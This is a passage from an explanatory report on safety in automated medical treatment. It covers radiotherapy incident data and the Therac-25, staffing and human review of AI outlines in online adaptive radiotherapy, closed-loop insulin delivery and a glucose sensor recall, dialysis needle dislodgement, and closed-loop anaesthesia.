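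Hindsight affects investigators too. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, and changed only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. An investigator who knows that the leaves were open may likewise think a therapist should obviously have seen them. To judge more fairly, the investigator would need to know how often the same screen showed something unusual that turned out to be harmless.

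Accident reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators choose cases that ended badly. The Tyler clinic, for example, is known because of its accidents, so its overdose rate can't be fairly compared with the rate for radiotherapy in general. The clinic had treated just over 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first overdose, and overdoses fatally injured two patients within three weeks, a rate of roughly 400 per 100,000 patients. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated about 3 harmful overdoses per 100,000 courses of treatment in the UK between 2000 and 2006. A fair comparison would include every patient at all eleven Therac-25 sites.

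The UK figure is also incomplete, because the law required hospitals to report overdoses but not underdoses, and they reported equipment faults to another agency. Digital Health's *CMO flags up issues with computerised radiotherapy* reports that England's Chief Medical Officer found that staff often discovered radiotherapy errors by chance. If so, they probably missed some errors altogether.

The same record can also look alarming or reassuring depending on the denominator. The *New York Times* found 621 radiotherapy mistakes in New York State records from 2001 to 2008. According to *NY Times article details radiation therapy errors* (Keen, 2010), the chairman of the American Society for Radiation Oncology replied that this was 0.0046% of an estimated 13.6 million treatments. He counted every session as a treatment, although one planning mistake can affect a whole course of sessions. The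 621 mistakes also included only those that hospitals had reported.

When a machine refuses an unsafe setting, or copies a number that a person would have mistyped, there is no accident to investigate, so nobody counts the errors that automation prevents. Accidents in manual work give some idea of what those errors might be. At one UK centre described by the Royal College of Radiologists, staff copying a plan from paper into a computer left out a wedge, a device that reduces part of the beam. The check before treatment missed the omission, and the patient received about 135% more radiation than intended over 14 sessions. Electronic transfer could have prevented this. Of the 29 incidents in the review in which the dose was more than 10 Gy above the intended level, four involved data that someone had typed incorrectly into such a system and five involved errors in calculation.

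Staff can also be wrong to distrust a machine. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016) describes such a case in Edinburgh. Radiographers calculated a dose by hand and forgot to divide it between two opposing beams. Checking software correctly showed that the result was 100% too high, but they thought the software was mistaken and asked a physicist for help. The physicist obtained a result that seemed to support the manual figure, for reasons the investigation could not establish. The patient received 40 Gy instead of 20 Gy. The report attributes the radiographers' response to a limited understanding of the software and a lack of confidence in using it for this kind of treatment.

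A hospital can use these reports to find out how a failure could happen and which barrier would stop it. The reports cannot show whether automation makes treatment safer overall, because none of them gives the number of errors with and without it. Findings about staffing have the same limitation. Inadequate staffing may well have contributed to the Glasgow accident, but the reports do not cover equally understaffed departments that had no accident.

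### What has changed in the machines

In 1987, regulators had the Therac-25 withdrawn from routine treatment until AECL redesigned it to include hardware safeguards against software errors. Since 1990, US law has required hospitals to report serious device incidents. Before that, only manufacturers and importers had to report them, which partly explains how AECL could tell one clinic after another that it knew of no similar injury.

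Many departments now use record-and-verify systems, which compare the machine's settings with the stored plan and block treatment if they do not match. Modern machines also monitor the position of each leaf during delivery. These systems prevent many slips at the console, but they can only check the machine against the stored plan. If that plan contains the wrong number of monitor units, as in Glasgow, or no leaf movements, as in New York, the settings can still match it.

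Measuring the radiation that reaches the patient is a check that depends less on the stored plan. The Royal College of Radiologists recommended that UK centres do this at the start of treatment for most patients. It can catch a large overdose after one session instead of nineteen, but it comes too late when a single burst is enough to kill. The ICRP report also recommends retesting equipment after every software update and checking how the update affects related procedures. This applies directly to Glasgow, where the danger lay in a manual step that the upgrade had left unchanged.

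In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 article looking back on the accidents, Leveson wrote that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Unlike the circuits in the Therac-20, such a backup can fail together with the system it is meant to protect against.

Newer treatments have also removed an incidental check. The ICRP report explains that when a treatment used a few simple beams, an experienced person could look at the monitor units and verify them to within a few per cent with a short calculation. This is no longer possible with intensity-modulated treatment, so staff depend more on a second program or a test on the machine, and online adaptive radiotherapy leaves no time for the machine test.

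## What is lost when a radiotherapy machine prepares and delivers treatment with few staff?

In conventional radiotherapy, staff prepare one plan over several days and deliver it at every session. Online adaptive radiotherapy repeats most of that preparation at each session, so a patient with 20 sessions may receive 20 different plans. Software does most of the preparation, and people review the results. Early services kept a doctor and a physicist at the machine for every session. Some hospitals have since handed much of the review to therapists.

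### One session, step by step

In *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis*, Zheng, Cummings and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 1,000 Ethos sessions at the University of Rochester. Most of the 50 patients had already had their prostate removed, and a session usually took 20 to 40 minutes. The table describes a session of this kind. Its last row applies only to machines that can follow a moving target.

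| Step | What the machine does | Who does this in conventional treatment | Check that shrinks or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | Scans the patient and aligns the original plan | Therapists match the day's image to the planning scan | The therapists' comparison of the two images |
| Outlining organs | Outlines the bladder, rectum and other nearby organs | Staff, days before treatment | The close look at the anatomy that drawing requires |
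| Outlining the target | Reshapes the original target to fit the day's anatomy | The oncologist | A fresh judgement of where the tumour is |
| Planning | Calculates a new plan | The dosimetrist | The dosimetrist's sense that a dose or outline is odd |
| Quality check | Recalculates the dose with a second program | The physicist, sometimes with a test on the machine | The machine test and an unhurried review |
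| Positioning and delivery | Takes a second scan, moves the couch and delivers the beam | Therapists | Little, if therapists stay |
| Motion monitoring | Follows the target and pauses or adjusts the beam | Therapists, who watch the monitors | The therapists' judgement of when to stop |

People still approve the outlines and the plan. In the sessions described in *Solution for the hot spots in adaptive radiotherapy planning for cervical cancer*, an oncologist also accepts the first scan. Ethos offers two plans to choose from: the original, realigned to the day's anatomy, and a newly adapted one.

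This review has to be quick, whereas a conventional plan can wait overnight for a physicist. The patient's bladder fills and gas moves through the bowel, so an adaptive plan can be out of date by the time a careful reviewer approves it. The software also takes some of the available time. For ten pancreatic cancer plans in *Workflow Considerations for Implementing a Cone-Beam CT-Guided Adaptive Radiation Therapy Program*, optimisation took almost 11 minutes on average with the full scan and just under 7 with a shortened one. *Body contour adaptation for weight-loss and bolus* puts a whole adaptive session on Ethos at 15 to 20 minutes, which would leave only a few minutes for each decision.

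Some machines adapt the treatment while the beam is on, which leaves no time for anyone to approve each adjustment. Staff can only watch and, if necessary, stop the beam. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, by Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, found that adapting in this way can create risks both during delivery and in the clinical work around it.

### Checks that disappeared with everyone in the room

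At Rochester, an oncologist, a physicist and therapists typically attended while the software adapted the plan. Staff delivered more than 99% of the sessions successfully, and every patient completed treatment. In eight sessions they had to restart, four times because of bowel gas, twice because the patient could not hold a full bladder and twice because the software crashed. In a ninth, the software did not register that the new plan was finished, and staff used the original plan.

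Even with this full team, the machine's design had removed some checks. When staff fall back on the original plan, Ethos aligns it automatically by maximising the overlap between the day's targets and the original ones. In two of the clinic's examples, the area around the removed prostate had moved relative to the lymph nodes. The alignment mostly followed the lymph node target because it was larger. Part of the prostate area would have received too little radiation, and in one patient the rectum would have received too much.

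In conventional treatment, therapists could have aligned the patient to the prostate area by eye, or overlaid the two images and noticed that the patient was poorly positioned. Ethos allowed neither, so staff could spot the problem only from the dose display. Zheng and colleagues warn that staff may easily miss it if they assume the fallback plan works like ordinary treatment.

An unexpected number of monitor units has also become a weaker warning sign. In 10% to 15% of the sessions, the adapted plan's monitor units differed by more than 20% from the original plan's, often without any obvious change in the patient. The team's earlier research suggested that the planning software's output varies at random and that these plans were still accurate. Staff who learn this will reasonably stop investigating such differences, including the rare difference that reflects a real problem.

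The two crashes occurred when outlines extended beyond the patient's body. Ethos tested for this only if someone edited an outline. A reviewer who looked too briefly to correct anything, and so accepted the automatic outlines unchanged, therefore also lost the software's check.

Other problems began before the patient arrived. Planners can define a structure that Ethos recalculates every day, such as the part of the bladder outside the target. If they use the wrong one of two similar tools, the structure looks correct in the original plan but does not update at the machine. The clinic now checks for this during planning.

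Having senior staff present still mattered. Two adapted plans had spots receiving more than 150% of the prescribed dose, when the intended limit was 107%. A therapist with a written limit could reject those plans. But physicians also rejected plans whose hot spots were close to a critical organ, though within the limits, and it is harder to write a rule for that.

### From a full team to a doctor on call

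When Massachusetts General Hospital was starting its adaptive radiotherapy service, five people took part in each session: two therapists, a physicist, a dosimetrist and an oncologist (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*). There is no agreed staffing level for physicists in such services, according to *Quantitative assessment of full time equivalent effort*.

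Doctors do not normally attend conventional sessions, so a service that removes the doctor from its sessions returns to the usual staffing. But the therapists now make decisions that a doctor or dosimetrist used to make days earlier.

Hospitals have made this change in stages. *RTTs at the helm* (Hales, Rodgers and colleagues, 2020) describes a "clinician-lite" service introduced for prostate cancer at the Christie in Manchester. The service used the simplest kind of adaptation, in which software shifts the plan to match the patient's position that day and recalculates it. Therapists matched the images, and physicists and therapists approved the plan within agreed limits. They needed a doctor's approval in fewer than 4% of sessions, but that figure may not apply where staff also have to redraw the target.

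Therapists at the Royal Marsden in London have gone further, outlining the target and organs for 20-session prostate treatments since 2021 and for five-session treatments since 2022, according to *Practice development perspective of RTT contouring in online adaptive radiotherapy* (Williams, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Physicists approve the plans, and the oncologist has to attend only the first session.

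*The Value of Radiation Therapists in Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Shepherd, Yim and colleagues, 2025) favours a model in which therapists also adapt the plan, a doctor is on call, and more of the quality assurance is done after the session. Those later checks can protect only the remaining sessions, and the doctor can solve a problem only if the therapists recognise it.

Therapists need considerable training for this role. The Christie taught its therapists MRI safety, anatomy, image matching and plan evaluation through tutorials, workshops, private study and rehearsals of the whole procedure. Shepherd and colleagues note that training differs between countries and that nobody has yet worked out its cost. Hospitals also need to check that staff complete the training. In the checklist study by Nealon and colleagues, only 60% of physicists and 29% of trainee physicists went through all the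 training material for the automated planning software.

Trained therapists outline treatment targets much as doctors do. *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring* (Williams, Mohajer and colleagues, 2025) found excellent agreement between the two professions for bladder cancer, and therapists differed among themselves about as much as doctors did. Plans based on the therapists' outlines covered the reference target acceptably. *Online adaptive MR-guided radiotherapy* (Rasing, Sikkes and colleagues, 2022) found the two groups similarly consistent for prostate cancer, rectal cancer and lymph nodes.

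Other studies of prostate cancer had similar results. Willigenburg, de Muinck Keizer and colleagues (2021) judged therapists' target outlines well suited to treatment in *Evaluation of daily online contour adaptation by radiation therapists*. In *Interobserver variation of clinical oncologists compared to therapeutic radiographers*, most of the therapists' outlines fell within the range of the doctors'. Shepherd and colleagues cite *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer contouring* (Adair Smith, Dunlop and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that trained therapists took about as much time as doctors, or less.

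These results are good evidence that therapists can do the routine work, but weaker evidence of how they would handle unusual days, because agreement on ordinary anatomy does not show whether a therapist would recognise that a tumour has spread into a new area. Two people who correct the same automatic outline may also agree partly because neither changed it much.

Having the doctor attend only the first session makes sense if repeated errors do the most damage. A mistake in one day's outline affects one session out of 20, whereas a wrong dose limit in the original plan can affect all of them. But the software may also make the same outlining mistake every day, and a doctor who attends once has only one chance to notice it.

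### What hospitals and patients gain

Automatic outlining saves time. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, outlining organs for head and neck cancer took a median of 55 minutes by hand, while correcting the AI's outlines took 17. The net saving was 28 minutes after allowing for processing. Outlines also varied less between cases done with AI. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, physicians agreed more with one another, and with their own earlier work, when they started from AI outlines. This agreement helps patients if the starting outline is good, but it can also mean that they all kept the same mistake.

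Patients benefit when the treatment plan fits their anatomy that day. At Rochester, adapted plans generally covered the target better and spared healthy organs more than the original plans did. Williams, Xue and colleagues cite evidence that adaptive treatment for prostate cancer allows narrower margins and fewer sessions, with fewer urinary and genital side effects.

The same team simulated what the Royal Marsden saves when therapists do the outlining. They timed each step of real sessions, then drew random durations from the observed patterns for 58 patients, the number eligible in one year. An oncologist cost £148 an hour, and a therapist or physicist £67. The table gives the results in 2022 prices.

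| Result | 20 sessions per patient | 5 sessions per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost per patient if doctors outline | £4,895 | £1,469 |
| Staff cost per patient if therapists outline | £3,028 | £1,047 |
| Doctors' attendance saved, all patients | 685 hours | 167 hours |
| Doctors' active work saved, all patients | 460 hours | 120 hours |

For 20-session treatment, the total saving was £108,311. Almost all of it, about £101,000, came from avoiding 685 hours of doctors' attendance at £148 an hour. Each patient has 19 sessions without a doctor, so this is about 37 minutes of attendance per session, and the doctor would have been working for only 25 of those minutes.

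A hospital could therefore save about a third of the doctors' time without giving up their review. Williams, Xue and colleagues note that oncologists can now review a session remotely from an office or clinic. A remote doctor could still correct the outline but would not be in the room to notice anything else.

The simulation also suggests that the machine could run 40 hours a week instead of 16, a 150% increase. The size of the increase depends heavily on local conditions, because this hospital's prostate specialists could cover only two days a week. If prostate patients kept their existing share of the machine, it could treat 33 more of them a year with 20 sessions each, or 132 more with five. The simulation compares costs, doctors' time and patient numbers, so it can't show whether therapists miss more or fewer errors than doctors.

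### Would fewer people make fewer mistakes?

Researchers have tried to predict the errors in adaptive treatment. In one method, systems-theoretic process analysis, they consider each action that staff perform and what could happen if staff omit it, do it wrongly or at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

Wong, Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making*, studied decisions at the Ethos console. They were concerned that hospitals may delegate real-time planning decisions to staff whose usual role does not include them. Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026), in *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, cite the study as evidence that mental overload can make staff cling to a first impression or overlook something in plain view.

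According to Foote and colleagues, Wong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that treatments needing fewer staff could have fewer errors if those staff were adequately trained. A smaller team has fewer handovers in which information can be lost, and it does not have to wait for an absent colleague while the patient's bladder fills. High-risk failures in the studies that Balaji and colleagues reviewed included poor handovers and unavailable staff, and one study also identified crowding and noise in the control room as a distraction.

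Foote and colleagues used the same method and recommended more review. They listed 496 unsafe actions and judged that existing checks would not reliably catch 239 of them. The most frequent causes were accidental omissions (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%). In response, their hospital certified all staff who work on adaptive treatment, had a trained physicist review each plan before the physician did, and had another physicist review every session afterwards.

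Physicists did most of that analysis, which may partly explain why physics oversight ranked so highly among the remedies. The service was also new, and the team expected some of these measures might become unnecessary once adaptive treatment was routine. A hazard analysis cannot show how many staff are best, because it lists possible errors but not how often they occur. Foote and colleagues could not determine whether their measures reduced errors, because they changed the procedures during the study.

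Balaji and colleagues combined 11 studies that used a related method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff score how likely and how serious each possible failure is. Of 300 failures, 49.6% counted as high-risk, mostly during the treatment session. Human or procedural factors played a part in 144 and outlining in 124. The scores reflect staff opinion as well as danger, and centres new to adaptive treatment often rated many failures as high-risk that experienced centres rated lower.

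Predictions can also miss what goes wrong. The Ethos clinic in Würzburg, Germany, whose hypothetical therapist-only workflow appeared earlier, listed 122 possible failures before it treated anyone. It repeated the exercise after a year and 400 sessions, in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*. According to Foote and colleagues, some of the listed failures turned out not to apply, and staff had encountered several others that nobody had predicted.

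*Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi-vendor environment* describes an unexpected error. Dosimetrists repeatedly set up ordinary treatments as adaptive ones because the adaptive templates began with "ART" and so came first in an alphabetical list. The department fixed this by removing the templates from the list and later renaming them.

Adaptive treatment may still be safer overall. Balaji and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Colbert and colleagues in which the median risk score fell when a clinic moved from conventional to adaptive treatment, partly because of repeated plan review and automated checks. The score is again based on staff judgement, but it counts both the risks the new method removes and those it adds.

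### Correcting an outline that starts out wrong

Experiments give firmer evidence about how well people review automatic work. In their bladder cancer experiment, Guberina and colleagues measured how much of an outlining error physicians remove. Thirteen physicians corrected the target outline on scans from ten sessions. They worked through the set three times, so each corrected the same anatomy starting from outlines made by three different methods. They did not know which method they were correcting and had an average of ten minutes per scan.

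The researchers measured the result on 13 small parts of the target's surface where two of the methods differed by more than 5 mm. On average, 70% of the original error remained after correction. The most effective physician left 43%, and the least effective made no improvement. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterward. Difficult anatomy alone cannot explain this, because the same physician corrected the same anatomy both times.

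Physicians with more than two years of outlining experience did only a little better than the least experienced group, leaving about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error uncorrected. A consensus of all 13 physicians' outlines still contained about 62% of the error. A second doctor who starts from the same wrong outline may therefore add little protection, as with any other common-cause failure.

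The researchers deliberately chose places where the software did badly, and most of the affected areas were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target's volume. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of these areas would have received less than 95% of the intended dose even after correction, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. Adaptive treatment could allow narrower margins, but these leave less room for errors that reviewers fail to correct.

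Adapting treatment with even this imperfect review may be better than not adapting it. Guberina and colleagues estimate that, if the result held for the whole target, the part of the margin that allows for internal changes could shrink to 70% of its conventional size.

Nealon and colleagues' checklist study gives error detection rates for finished plans at two levels of experience. Besides the eight physicists whose results appeared earlier, the study included 14 trainee physicists, randomly assigned to work with or without a shorter checklist. The last two columns of the table cover one planted error, a plan whose target coverage did not match the prescription.

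| Reviewers | All errors, no checklist | All errors, checklist | Coverage error, no checklist | Coverage error, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 68% | 88% | 50% | 100% |
| Trainee physicists | 53% | 70% | 0% | 17% |

The trainees also spent less time on each plan, so inexperience may not explain the whole gap. The checklist's effect on them could be due to chance. But their near-total failure on target coverage suggests that some errors are visible only to someone who knows the anatomy well. A hospital that hands review to less experienced staff should test them separately on that kind of error.

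Clues on the screen do not always help physicists detect errors. In their test of prescription and margin errors, Court and colleagues put "NonStandardMargin" in the names of the wrongly planned targets in the second half of the set, but detection did not improve. The researchers suggest that the physicists paid little attention to the names because they did not expect to find margin information there.

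Staff also need to know whether anyone has already reviewed an outline. At a department described in *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, staff were sometimes unsure of this when they approved a plan. In another case, someone kept the software's default name for a lymph node target, and the nodes were planned for too low a dose. When the department temporarily had to use another company's software, the outlines needed more frequent and more serious corrections. Staff who had learned to trust the first product would have had to trust the new one less from the start.

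### How near is full automation?

Specialists in 2024 mostly expected people to stay involved. Callens, Malone and colleagues (2024) compared radiotherapy with aviation in *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?* and concluded that human judgement was irreplaceable, particularly in complex cases. In a debate at a European radiotherapy congress that year, 83% voted against the motion that bots would deliver the entire course of care by 2040, according to Physics World's *Will future radiotherapy be delivered entirely by AI bots?*

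Andrew Hope, arguing for automation, said that cancer cases will roughly double by 2040 and that hospitals cannot treat them all without it. Andre Dekker replied that staff train for 11 years and that software makes mistakes no person would, such as drawing a liver on a scan of a head. Stine Korreman answered that engineers can find out why a model made a mistake and retrain it, which is much harder with a person. Eliana Vasquez Osorio pointed out that an oncologist who sees a patient struggling to walk may choose a gentler treatment, and that therapists who talk to patients every day notice when they deteriorate.

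Hope's argument explains why hospitals want automation, but it doesn't show that automation will be safe. Dekker's examples come from 2024 software, and retraining can remove errors of that kind. Vasquez Osorio's objection is harder to answer with a better model, because the software can only use recorded information. That objection also supports keeping therapists in the room, as therapist-led services do, more than it supports keeping a doctor at the console.

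Some researchers are more confident about automating the preparation. Court and colleagues expect automated outlining and planning from start to finish to become commonplace within a few years, and say clinics have already reported early use. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI-based auto-segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom (2024) found that gross failures were extremely rare in the head and neck organs they tested. They suggest that if automatic quality checks become accurate enough, hospitals may soon not need a person to inspect every outline. Williams, Xue and colleagues think that doctors may eventually stop attending even the first session.

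The case for dropping human approval is weaker for the tumour than for the organs around it. The target includes tissue where cancer may have spread undetected, so its edge does not always follow anything visible on the scan. At the department that switched products, AI halved the time for outlining organs but saved almost none for targets. The evidence that people review poorly supports both sides, because it makes human approval look like a weak safeguard but also means that hospitals cannot count on the remaining reviewer to make up for the software's mistakes.

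Commercial systems still depend on people. *Dosimetric Validation of Ethos Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* describes version 2.1 of Ethos, which draws outlines and replans treatment automatically but gives staff a workspace to review and correct the outlines. Therapists still position the patient and watch the delivery. Guberina and colleagues report that adaptive systems approved in the US and Europe are meant to assist staff, with a qualified clinician approving the outlines and both a physician and a physicist approving each new plan. The Royal Marsden already delegates the physician's role in later sessions.

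## What has happened where treatment already runs with few or no staff?

Many people with diabetes, and some with kidney failure, run automated treatment at home with no professional present, sometimes while they sleep. In operating theatres and intensive care, machines adjust drugs, oxygen and breathing support without waiting for approval, though a specialist is usually nearby. Radiotherapy services, including therapist-led ones, keep trained staff at the machine.

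### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, and over several hours the blood can become dangerously acidic (ketoacidosis). Too much insulin lowers glucose, and a severe drop can cause seizures or unconsciousness.

In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where changes appear several minutes later than in the blood. Software uses the reading, the recent trend and the insulin already given to predict future glucose levels and adjust the pump. Insulin keeps working for hours, and the pump cannot remove it. When glucose is falling, the system can only withhold more insulin and sound an alarm to prompt the wearer to eat sugar.

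Before sensors, people pricked a finger several times a day, tested a drop of blood on a strip and chose their own dose. If they doubted a result, they could repeat the test with a fresh strip. Early sensors still needed finger-prick tests for calibration, so wearers regularly compared the sensor's readings with blood tests. Many current sensors are factory-calibrated, and their makers intend them to replace routine finger-prick tests. This spares people a painful chore that many skipped, but it removes a regular comparison that could expose a faulty sensor.

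Glucose control improves with automation. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Sue Brown and colleagues gave 112 people a closed-loop system and 56 people a sensor and pump without closed-loop control. The closed-loop group's time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent about 13 fewer minutes a day below the range. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, so the trial could not show whether automation prevents it.

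*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis in young people* (Beate Karges and colleagues, 2025) included enough patients to examine these rarer events. It compared 7,088 closed-loop users aged 2 to 20 with 6,834 young people who had a sensor and pump without automatic control.

| Events per 100 patient-years | Closed loop | Sensor and pump only |
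|---|---|---|
| Severe low blood sugar | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Low blood sugar with coma | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 |

The difference in severe low blood sugar could be due to chance, but closed-loop users had fewer comas and nearly twice as much ketoacidosis. One possible reason for the extra ketoacidosis is that when a pump's tube blocks or comes loose, the software orders more insulin, which never reaches the body. The wearer may trust the system to deal with the rising glucose and wait too long to change the tube. But the researchers did not assign the treatments at random, and doctors may have given closed-loop systems to young people who were already at higher risk.

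In both studies, patients or their families managed the treatment with or without the automation. The results therefore support giving a machine to people who would otherwise do the work alone, but they don't show what would happen if a hospital replaced a nurse with a machine.

### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low glucose readings. By 14 November, the company had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the first alert from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By 7 January 2026, reported injuries had risen to 860, with no further deaths, and FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* puts the recall in the agency's most serious class.

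The fault affected about 3 million sensors in the US, according to epocrates' *Abbott flags risk of inaccurate low glucose readings in some Libre 3* (2025), and roughly half of them had probably expired or been used. Only 57 of the first 736 injury reports, and none of the deaths, came from the US. Like the UK radiotherapy reports, these figures don't give a reliable rate, and the sensor may not have caused every reported injury. The increase after November could also include older events that people reported only after hearing of the fault.

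The agency says a person might respond to a falsely low reading by eating too much carbohydrate or by skipping or delaying insulin. The totals do not separate people who make these decisions themselves from closed-loop users, whose software can withhold insulin automatically in response to the same false reading. Suppose a sensor always reads 150 mg/dL too low and the software aims for a reading of 110. It will withhold insulin until the reading climbs to 110, when the true level is 260. The screen then shows excellent control while the wearer's glucose stays far above the target range. If the error is larger or keeps growing, the pump may deliver almost no insulin, and ketoacidosis can follow within hours.

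The alarms offer little protection because they depend on the same sensor (a common-cause failure). A false low alarm can make matters worse by prompting the wearer to eat sugar. FDA advises using a blood glucose meter whenever the readings do not match symptoms or expectations. The finger-prick provides an independent check, but only for someone who notices thirst or nausea and suspects the sensor. A small child may not be able to do this, and a sleeping adult may not notice symptoms until morning.

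A sensor that read too high would be more dangerous in a closed loop. The software would give the wearer insulin they did not need, and the resulting low blood sugar could leave them too confused to respond.

### Dialysis and the dislodged needle

Haemodialysis does the work of failed kidneys. A machine pumps blood out through one needle, cleans it in a filter and returns it through a second needle, called the venous needle. The machine controls the blood pump, the composition and temperature of the dialysis fluid, and how much water it removes from the patient. Many newer machines also fill and rinse their own tubing, test their sensors and guide the user through the set-up on a screen. A person still has to insert the needles and tape them down.

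In a clinic, haemodialysis patients sit in rows for several hours, usually three times a week, while nurses and technicians move between them. Only about 2% of US haemodialysis patients have treatment at home, some with a relative to help, according to KFF Health News' *‘It Was a Bloodbath’*. At home, there are no staff in the room who might notice a problem.

The most important problem to notice is a venous needle that slips out. The pump keeps drawing blood from the patient but returns it to the bed or the floor. Stronach and Spooner (2023) explain in *STOP Haemodialysis Line Disconnection Guidance* that losing the other needle is usually less serious, because air enters the tube and the machine's air detector stops the pump. Losing the venous needle causes no such clear change inside the machine.

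The machine measures the pressure in the returning blood, but most of that pressure comes from forcing blood through a narrow needle, and only a small part comes from the blood vessel beyond it. Suppose the pressure is normally 160 mmHg, with 25 of that coming from the vessel. Staff set the alarm limit 30 to 40 mmHg below this, say at 125, because with a tighter limit the alarm would sound whenever the patient moved. If the needle falls out, the pump still has to push blood through it, so the pressure drops only to 135 and the alarm doesn't sound.

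*Detection of Needle Dislodgement Using Extracorporeal Pressure Signals* reports that the standard alarm detects only 50% of needle dislodgements. The American Nephrology Nurses Association (2023) recommends that staff, patients and carers know that the pressure monitor often fails to detect a dislodged needle.

Patient Safety Solutions cites a review that puts the onset of shock at a loss of 30% to 40% of the blood, or 1.5 to 2 litres for an adult with 5 litres. A patient loses 2 litres in 6 minutes and 40 seconds at a typical flow of 300 ml a minute, and in 4 minutes at 500 ml a minute. Someone has to stop the pump within a few minutes, though doing so is easy.

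Scheduled checks are too infrequent to achieve this. UK guidance recommends checking the needles of the highest-risk patients every 30 to 60 minutes. If a needle can come out at any moment, checks every 30 minutes would catch only 22% of dislodgements before the patient had lost 2 litres at the slower flow, and hourly checks would catch 11%. The guidance therefore also recommends that patients keep their needles uncovered, and it automatically rates anyone in a side room as high-risk. A passing nurse who sees blood on a sleeve may protect the patient better than the formal check.

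Patients who have dialysis at home have to notice bleeding themselves. Nieltje Gedney, a West Virginia patient who had used dialysis for ten years, was half asleep beside her machine when she felt something warm and wet in her armpit. She pressed on the wound and switched off the pump. Ankur Shah, a kidney specialist, told KFF Health News that a patient who takes a minute or two to recognise the bleeding must then act while going into shock.

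Estimates of how often dislodgements happen vary widely. A Portuguese study found 88 in about 733,000 sessions, or 12 per 100,000. A review of US veterans' clinics found 47 dislodgements and similar disconnections in 2.5 million sessions, or about 2 per 100,000. Differences in reporting could explain much of the gap. At the Portuguese rate, a clinic with 100 patients would have about two cases a year, so its nurses would learn to recognise them. A patient on three sessions a week would average one every 53 years, and may have to deal with the first one alone.

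The same article reports a disagreement about whether the danger is greater at home or in clinics. Outset Medical, which makes a home machine and so has a commercial interest in the answer, says it has received no reports of dislodgements at home, and argues that clinic patients often sleep under blankets while staff watch several people. The nurses' association and ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical devices, are more worried about home patients. Both sides could be partly right, because an alert patient at home may notice a dislodgement sooner than a busy nurse would, while a sleeping patient may not notice it at all. The US does not collect figures that could settle the question.

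### A sensor for blood

A cheap sensor patch taped over the needle can detect bleeding that the pressure monitor misses, and some European machines then stop the pump and clamp the line automatically. When KFF Health News investigated, no machine in use in the US had software that could respond to the patch's signal. American patients could buy a separate alarm for $649 and patches for about $2.25 each, or roughly $1,000 for the first year at three sessions a week. Medicare, the public insurance that covers most dialysis patients, did not pay for them.

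Software might achieve something similar with the sensors that machines already have. The pressure-signal study trained a program to look for traces of the patient's heartbeat in the machine's two pressure readings, which change when the needle comes out. It detected dislodgements within 12 to 17 seconds, after the loss of 24 to 143 ml of blood. But most of the tests took place in a laboratory, so they don't show how often the program would miss a dislodged needle or raise a false alarm in routine use.

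Overall survival at home looks good, but the patients are not typical. In *Survival in Daily Home Hemodialysis and Matched Thrice-Weekly In-Center Hemodialysis Patients* (2012), Eric Weinhandl and colleagues compared 1,873 home patients with 9,365 clinic patients of similar age and health. The risk of death was 13% lower at home. But home patients must be able and willing to learn the treatment, and matching on medical records cannot fully account for that. Home patients also had more sessions each week, which may have helped them regardless of where they were treated.

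The study also provides almost no evidence about the risk of needles coming out during dialysis. Redsense Medical, which sells a blood-sensing alarm, estimates that such accidents kill three Americans a week. That would be about one in 3,200 haemodialysis patients a year, whereas more than one in ten die each year from all causes. Even if home treatment doubled the needle risk, the effect would be too small to see in a comparison of overall survival.

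### Closed loops in hospital

A closed-loop anaesthesia system works much like an insulin system, but it usually uses electrical signals from the brain to estimate how deeply unconscious the patient is. A monitor converts these signals into a score, and software adjusts the flow of propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to keep the score in a target range. Some systems also control pain relief and muscle relaxation.

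*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* describes a trial of a system that controls all three drugs. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* tested propofol control at three centres. CU Anschutz (2026), the University of Colorado's medical campus, announced a trial in which a device used a fingertip sensor to adjust hospital patients' oxygen supply.

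| Treatment | Patients | Time on target, closed loop | Time on target, manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-drug anaesthesia | 120 | 87% | 65% |
| Propofol for preschool children | 119 | 80% | 74% |
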